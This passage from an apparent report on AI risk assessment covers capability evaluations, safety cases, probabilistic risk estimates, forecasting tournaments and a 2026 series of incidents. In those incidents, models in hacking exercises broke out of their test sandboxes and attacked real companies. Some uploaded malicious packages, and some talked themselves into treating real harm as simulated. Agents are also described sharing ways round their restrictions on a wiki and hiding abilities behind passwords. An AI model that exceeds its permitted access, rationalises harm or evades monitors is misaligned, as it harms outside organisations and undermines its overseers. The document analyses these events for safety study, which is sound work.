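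The testers use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, because they can't ask a team to build a weapon. Anthropic ran some evaluations with human participants or experts and others automatically. One automated task for CB-2 involves modelling and designing sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. In another, the model has to predict whether altered versions of the shell of the adeno-associated virus will still package genetic material. This virus doesn't cause disease, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy.

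The test produces a score, whose meaning depends on what the tester compares it with. In an invented example, leading specialists get 70 percent of such predictions right and the model gets 80 percent. The model has beaten the specialists at one step of a long process, but it might still fail at another, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. A team without a specialist would then be stuck at that step. A score of 50 percent would be mild evidence against CB-2, though better tools might raise the model's score.

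No score automatically means that a model has crossed the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, because its best tests changed too often and fixed ones could miss new risks. Its staff now weigh the results together and argue for a conclusion. They concluded that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement they held "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had said that the same judgement was "much less clear" for the previous model, Mythos 5, than for earlier ones. It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could already give well-funded attackers significant help.

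The same system card reports a test of whether the model could run a campaign to influence people. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but a threshold that a company can set aside after its model reaches it does not work like a limit on nuclear yield.

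The last step is the choice of safeguards. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because malicious experts can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos, which answers more of these questions. Anthropic therefore acted without waiting for proof of CB-2, and its doubts about which side of the threshold the model was on mattered more than the threshold's exact position. This improves safety, but it also blocks harmless questions from the many biologists without special access.

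### Why a low score proves little

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the general problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task. If it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. Someone else might get more out of the same model with a cleverer prompt, better software around it, more computing power or some further training. An evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do:

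true capability ≥ the best result that any tester has obtained

For safety, developers mostly want an upper bound on a model's abilities, so they can say it can't do something dangerous. The Los Alamos staff could get an upper bound on a warhead's yield because they understood how a chain reaction grows. AI testers have no comparable theory for predicting how much better a model might do with another month of effort.

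Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can be informative about some kinds of misuse if the testers try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. A company that employs good biologists and has full access to its own model may well get more out of it than a small terrorist group could through an ordinary account. That comparison is reassuring only while the company controls access. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, attackers can keep trying for years, using methods that didn't exist when the company ran its tests.

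They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own. With these systems, the relevant effort comes from the model itself, which may find approaches its testers never thought of or may deliberately do badly on tests. They also think evaluations can't reliably forecast what the next model will be able to do.

Developers have tried to deal with this by leaving a margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it can act before a model reaches them. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between its current models and a dangerous level of capability. It dropped that figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The size of the margin is therefore a matter of judgement, which can be wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's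 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Later research has made the lower bound somewhat tighter. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring the ability out without it. Good prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a programming task when the ability was better hidden. They recommend that testers use further training wherever they can. However, the researchers knew when they had found all of the ability because they had hidden it themselves, an advantage that real testers lack.

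Google calls for conservative tests of whether a model can help with weapons, because it assumes that attackers might try harder than its own testers to get that help. It makes an exception for the danger that a model could speed up AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at this than Google itself. It can therefore look at how much its own researchers are gaining from a model, and the result should be close to the true figure as long as the model performs as well as it can.

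### How much risk is acceptable

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI it will tolerate, so the companies have decided for themselves, a problem that better tests wouldn't fix. In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, an engineer has to show that a system meets a standard somebody else has set. In their view, AI companies and safety organisations have replaced this with looser terms of their own, and have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower standards, including for military uses.

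The three companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as replacing a rare expert. A risk threshold states how likely a given harm may be before the system is too dangerous to use. Carl Walske's limits of 1968 were risk thresholds, because each named a harm, a probability and the conditions under which it applied. None of the three companies' main thresholds contains a probability. Google requires that risk be at an "acceptable level" and balances safety against innovation. Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify the risks. California's figures for deaths and damage define how large a harm has to be but not how often it may happen, and the European code leaves developers to write their own criteria for accepting risk.

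The companies also largely judge their own work. At Google, an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report. Anthropic's board and a trust can request an outside review, but the company's policy requires one only if the report covers a model that can automate research and the public version omits important information.

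Khlaaf and Myers West may be a little generous to the nuclear precedent. Walske set the American limits with no public debate, and his numbers were somewhat arbitrary. But as a Pentagon official, he had some distance from the laboratories that designed the warheads. A legislature or regulator could set limits for AI with similar independence, without first answering the philosophical question of how safe is safe enough.

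Choosing a maximum probability would be harder, because the limit has to refer to an outcome. A regulator could set one limit for a single canonical worst case, but for a list of dangers it needs a limit for each and some way to compare them, since a safeguard against one may increase another. For manipulation or loss of control, it would also have to decide what counts as the event.

### A system with no defined surroundings

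Engineers also object that nobody can say whether a set of tests covered most of the conditions a general-purpose model will meet or hardly any. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. This describes the conditions in which a car is meant to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. An engineer can test the car against that description and say that it is safe in those conditions. A general-purpose model has no such description, because its developer sells it for almost any task.

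The usual reply is to ask whether a model is safe for a particular use, rather than safe in general. A safety case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, adapts it to AI. The top-level claim might be that a particular model, offered to the public through a particular service, will not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can check.

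Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show why the stated use matters. Their weights are identical, so no test of the model alone could tell them apart. A safety case for Fable would depend on the filters that block biological questions and on how often people get around them, while one for Mythos would depend mainly on how carefully Anthropic vets its users. Neither safety case would hold if Anthropic published the weights, because people could then run the model without the filters or the vetting.

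Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish several kinds of safety argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it even if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. Anthropic expects developers to move from the first kind towards the last as models improve. An early case that a model won't carry out sabotage can simply rest on what the model can't do. Later cases will need restrictions on access, monitoring, and evidence about how the model tends to behave. The first kind of argument needs an upper bound on capability, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations can't provide. The second partly avoids this need, but the developer then has to show that the safeguards would work against a model more capable than its tests suggest.

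Specifying the environment an AI agent runs in doesn't guarantee that the agent stays in it. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but even a harmless escape means that one of the safety case's assumptions was false.

### Multiplying along a pathway

A safety case can be persuasive without showing how large the remaining risk is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, tries to estimate that risk with methods borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors start with features of the system, such as its abilities, knowledge and available tools, and trace how each might lead to harm. They also work backwards from serious harms to the features that could cause them. They then assign each pathway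 a likelihood band and a severity band, record the evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

The method suits a list of hazards well, because it doesn't need one worst case. It needs a set of end states and the paths to them. The table follows one path, for a model that the public can use. **The probabilities are invented.**

| Step | Chance | Where evidence might come from |
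|---|---|---|
| A well-funded group tries to use the model to make a biological weapon. | 20% a year | Intelligence about such groups |
| It gets past the safeguards. | 10% | Attempts by hired testers to do the same |
| The model's help turns a failed project into a working weapon. | 5% | Capability evaluations |
| The group uses the weapon and causes mass deaths. | 20% | Studies of past attacks and epidemics |
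| **All four** | **0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000** | |

A capability evaluation is relevant to only one of these four steps. If the group steals the weights, it skips the second step, and the risk rises tenfold to 1 in 500 for each year that a group has them. The developer can compare this increase with the effect of better filters and decide where to spend its money, which a list of thresholds wouldn't help it do.

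The total is much less certain than it looks. Suppose each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the true risk could be 3^4 = 81 times higher or lower, anywhere from about 1 in 62 to 1 in 405,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a plausible range is closer to a factor of nine either way, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 45,000. Even this narrower range might include both acceptable and unacceptable risks, but no one has defined the boundary between them.

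The steps can also share a cause, as they can in a reactor. Suppose that in one year out of ten, someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards. In that year, the chance of an attempt doubles to 40 percent and the chance of getting past the safeguards rises to 80 percent, which makes the risk 16 times as high. Averaged over the decade, the risk is 1 in 2,000 a year instead of 1 in 5,000. More tests of the old safeguards would not reveal this increase, because an attacker has changed the conditions.

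Reactor analysts had records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI assessors have no such records for most of these steps and must rely on expert opinion, which is why Wisakanto and colleagues stress writing the assumptions down. The approach is still useful for misuse, where the steps are clear and people can argue about each number. For loss of control, some of the probabilities would be for choices made by a system that may respond to the safeguards. An assessor would struggle to map the path to gradual disempowerment, because the path has no obvious first step and each company or government that hands over a decision changes the odds that others will do the same.

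## What AI testing has missed

AI companies usually test for harm that begins with a malicious user or with an AI system that has aims of its own. In a series of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, the harm began with the tests themselves. Companies were measuring how well their models could hack, in exercises that were supposed to be isolated from external systems, and the models broke into outside organisations' systems.

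### Four exercises on the real internet

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet and found three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September, with a much more detailed study of the models' behaviour.

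All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find secret information, called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions, which is normal in such tests because they are meant to measure what the model itself can do.

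| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. | It nearly always described the machine as part of the exercise. |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, and took data. | It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. |
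| Mythos 5 | It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database as a result. | It kept stating that it was in a simulation. |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. | It decided that it was on a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake, and stopped. |

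The harm was tiny compared with the catastrophes the companies' frameworks cover. In July, Anthropic judged that the worst of it was Opus 4.7's access to several hundred rows of one company's data. But the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's written reasoning often described the internet as part of the simulation, and the prompt gave it reason to think so. In September the company changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company had also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, an explanation it later backed away from.

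The new interpretation relied heavily on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it was shown. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which the company calls biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

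Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It responded to a lack of permission but not to evidence that the target was real. It engaged with the real company's site in about 69 percent of the restarts, and a record showing that the business was years old only lowered that to 67 percent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A developer who assumed that both models had made the same mistake would therefore have fixed only one of them.

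Other testers had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't be the whole explanation. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four large developers were affected, so the problem was evidently more than one contractor's mistake.

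### When the test is the initiating event

In this case, the safety test itself was the initiating event. If nobody had asked these models to hack anything, those organisations would not have been attacked in this way. In most of the scenarios earlier in this report, the initiating event is something a safety test is meant to help prevent, such as the release of a dangerous model.

Nuclear testers have made the same kind of mistake. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, far exceeded its predicted yield because its designers had treated lithium-7 as practically inert. When fast neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced tritium, a type of hydrogen that fuses readily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was outside the zone that the Americans had closed to shipping. One of the boat's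 crew died that September.

Bravo's designers underestimated the device's power, and its organisers underestimated how far the effects would travel. OpenAI's incident resembles the first error, since its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what its model could do. Anthropic's incidents are closer to the second, because its models used basic methods, well within their known abilities, in an exercise that had no effective boundary.

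The comparison holds less well for how quickly the problem was noticed. Everyone at Bikini knew within moments that something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic didn't find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August. The company's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed it. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

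The physicists could also add the missing reaction to their equations and correct every later prediction. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one. It has evidence that more training in respecting boundaries reduces the problem, but it can't calculate how a new model will behave in an exercise nobody has tried.

A hacking test also becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the testers remove safeguards from a system whose abilities they don't yet know. The Los Alamos staff dealt with a similar problem by adding a little more plutonium each time. AI testers could copy part of that approach by starting with the model in complete isolation and adding access gradually. But they would need some reason to think that its behaviour in isolation predicts its behaviour outside.

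### What models do when they think nothing is real

People who worry about AI testing have mostly feared that a model will recognise a test and behave well until it ends. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model described the real world as a test and behaved badly. Both problems arise because a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks its actions have consequences, and it can wrongly think that they do or that they don't.

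Anthropic measured this by building a simulated version of the faulty exercise, in which the only way to get the flag was to go outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor played the rest of the world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In 82 percent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the computers and the people were real.

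Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

These figures are hard to interpret because the models were right that the environment was a simulation. An AI had written some of the messages in it, and they read that way. A model that attacks an obviously fake company may be safe around a real one. But Mythos 5 also argued that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, which is a reason not to rely on this possibility.

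The researchers also showed models records of the real incidents and asked whether the systems were real. At the decisive points in the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents, Mythos 5.1's answers were yes about 65 and 79 percent of the time. For Mythos 5 and another model, Opus 4.8, the range was 0 to about 22 percent. In a separate set of questions, Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm more readily when it was told that no outside observer would see them. This is fairly direct evidence that being observed changes the model's reports, but it is not evidence of a change in its actions.

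Training may encourage models to assume that a situation is simulated. They practise on mock websites and invented companies, where that assumption is usually correct, and Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards it whenever they are unsure. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour, in one case paying with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that nothing was real.

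The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic tested its models in two other scenarios. In one, a model couldn't complete its tasks without probing the limits of its test environment (its "sandbox"). The other was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severe harm in the faulty exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
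| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only the third scenario would have found these models equally safe. One who used only the second would have worried most about Sonnet 4.6 and cleared Mythos 5.1. The third scenario could detect a dangerous model, because a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. The fact that Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in that scenario is therefore informative, but only about that kind of situation.

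### What METR doubted

If tests depend this much on their conditions, a company's overall judgement that its models are safe needs outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

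They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that the company left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a company's methods might miss a high risk, a reassuring result can be much weaker evidence that the risk is low. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would miss a high risk one time in ten, a reassuring result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If they would miss it eight times in ten, the same result lowers it only to about 8 percent.

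In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's agreement depended on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

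Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The reason METR found most convincing will also be the first to stop applying as models improve, leaving the safeguards and alignment training that METR trusted less.

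Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects. Mythos 5 had already provided an example of such misalignment.

### The list, the conditions or the safeguards

The incidents are only weak evidence that the lists of hazards were too short. OpenAI and Google already had thresholds for cyberattacks, Anthropic was testing for hacking skills when the incidents happened, and the European code lists loss of control. In February and March 2026, before any of the disclosures, METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

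The testers had a clear definition of failure. "The model entered a real outside system without permission" is about as easy to recognise as a nuclear yield above four pounds, and they could write it down without agreeing on AI's worst case. But the companies had not prepared for the route to failure, in which a model did harm while working on its assigned task, with no malicious user and no sign of a hidden goal. Engineers had made much the same mistake before the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

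*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how AI agents on a web research task turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Independent researchers found about 18,000 posts, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Companies that test one model at a time can easily miss this kind of cooperation. Slower harms, such as people gradually losing influence over their institutions, would be even harder to find because they wouldn't show up in a search of test records for break-ins.

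The safeguards failed more plainly. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the Hugging Face breach mainly a problem of containment, and McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

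Another of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat none of the events as real. Developers often read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, but when researchers removed the reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

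Isolation would have prevented the harm, but it would also have left Anthropic unaware of how Mythos 5 behaved. Its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now calls that decision a mistake.

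Running the same tests more times might not have helped. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke argue that developers mostly test for common failures that do little harm, so a model can misbehave less often while the total harm grows. The costliest 1 percent of 25,400 coding-agent sessions accounted for 20 percent of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. Two statistical curves fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 on one curve and about $760,000 on the other. A developer with only the original sessions can't easily tell which outcome to expect.

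The incidents did little damage, and if serious failures first appear at this scale, developers may have time to correct them. The newer models also did better on most of the follow-up tests. Anthropic went looking for incidents that the victims hadn't noticed, published them within days, released the record of the worst one and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no sign that agents had hacked anyone. But Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and outsiders found the wiki.

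Weak safeguards therefore caused most of the harm, and the test conditions caused most of the surprise. The safeguards are probably easier to fix, since engineers know how to disconnect a computer from the internet and can check that they have done so. The conditions are harder to fix because fully sealing a test makes it safer but also gives the model more clues that nothing in it is real, so testers learn less about what the model would do elsewhere.

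## Whether an AI catastrophe can be foreseen

Developers can only test a model that already exists. Governments that want to prevent a catastrophe also have to guess what later models will be able to do and how people will use them. They can look ahead in three ways. They can start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, and adjust it by judgement. They can build a causal model, which breaks an outcome into steps and gives each step a probability. Or they can write a scenario, a detailed story of how events might unfold, with or without a probability.

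| Method | What it has to work with for nuclear war | What it has to work with for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 81 years without use in war, and dozens of near misses | A few years of capable agents, with small incidents and no large disaster |
| Causal models | A record for early steps, such as false alarms, but not for later ones | Almost no record for any step |
| Scenarios | Known weapons, known owners and one end state | Systems that nobody has built yet, and several end states |

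### What the record can tell

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the rule of three, 81 years without an event put the 95 percent upper bound on the annual risk of nuclear use at just under 4 percent. A risk that high would give a better than 90 percent chance of nuclear use before 2100, so the record since 1945 does not rule out a high risk.

Counting near misses doesn't lower the upper bound on the yearly chance of nuclear war. Suppose all 60 incidents in the collection by Baum and colleagues could have led to war. None did, so the upper bound is 3/60, or 5 percent, per incident. Incidents occurred at a rate of 60/72 a year over the 72 years they considered. Multiplying the two gives 3/72 a year, the same bound we would get from counting only the years without war. Near misses are useful only if historians can establish how close each one came to war and which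 safeguard stopped it. Historians still disagree about both for the submarine off Cuba.

The AI record is much shorter. If capable AI agents have existed for three years, the exact upper bound on the yearly risk of catastrophe is 63 percent, which is too high to be useful. The years also aren't comparable, because developers keep replacing the models. For a takeover by superintelligence, there have been no trials so far.

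Forecasters therefore look for similar events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the usual candidates: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. It argues that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right for extinction, but the lack of similar events is less of a problem for smaller harms that recur. Americans reported $10.3 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, and a forecaster can at least extend that trend and later check the forecast against reported losses.

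### A tournament about the end of the world

The largest attempt to forecast these risks by judgement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the design. The institute recruited 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants debated in teams, mostly in writing. They could earn money for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

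The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts on that subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the relative gap on nuclear war depended on the outcome. Experts thought an AI catastrophe almost six times as likely as superforecasters did, and a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely. They thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely, and extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely. The two groups came close to agreeing about a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people, which analysts have studied since the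 1950s. They disagreed about whether such a war could kill everyone, which depends on poorly understood effects such as nuclear winter.

Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and the prize money. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement probably reflects general outlook. Recruitment may have widened the gap, since about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The wording of questions can also affect estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Wording probably affects experts less, but nobody knows how much less.

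Some of the short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

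The experts' forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are right about extinction. They seem to have expected faster progress in general, which was right for AI but wrong for green hydrogen. They expected hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as the least accurate.

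### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" half began with a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" half with 0.1 percent. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent.

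The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other, but the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The second, that they expected different things in the next few years, accounted for little of the gap. The best question the group found was whether evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Settling it in 2030 would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap.

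The third explanation, different expectations about the distant future, had much more support. Both sides thought that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. Over the next thousand years, and counting a broader range of terrible outcomes, the concerned group put the risk at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. The fourth explanation, different worldviews, also had support. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived.

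In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about what AI will become and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result closely matches the institute's study. More facts about today's models may therefore do less to settle the argument than either side hopes.

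The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

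| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. The fivefold difference for 2100 is about as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022, so the speed of progress may account for much of the worry. For a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, experts gave 62 percent and superforecasters, usually the less worried group, gave 70 percent.

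Forecasts of this kind can go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. A forecasting question can also be worded too narrowly to cover a surprising event. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

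### If every route to survival fails

If people disagree mostly about causes, it may help to put the causes in a model where everyone can see them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), do this in reverse. They ask how humanity could survive and count a catastrophe as the case in which every way of surviving fails. They list four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
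- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI that wants to.

Destruction, for them, includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they look thousands of years ahead. They compare the situation to four coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second. In symbols, with T, C, A and O for the four routes,

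P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails, given that T fails) × P(A fails, given that T and C fail) × P(O fails, given that T, C and A fail)

If each of these is 50 percent, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. Other inputs give very different answers.

| View | Chance that each route works (T, C, A, O) | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
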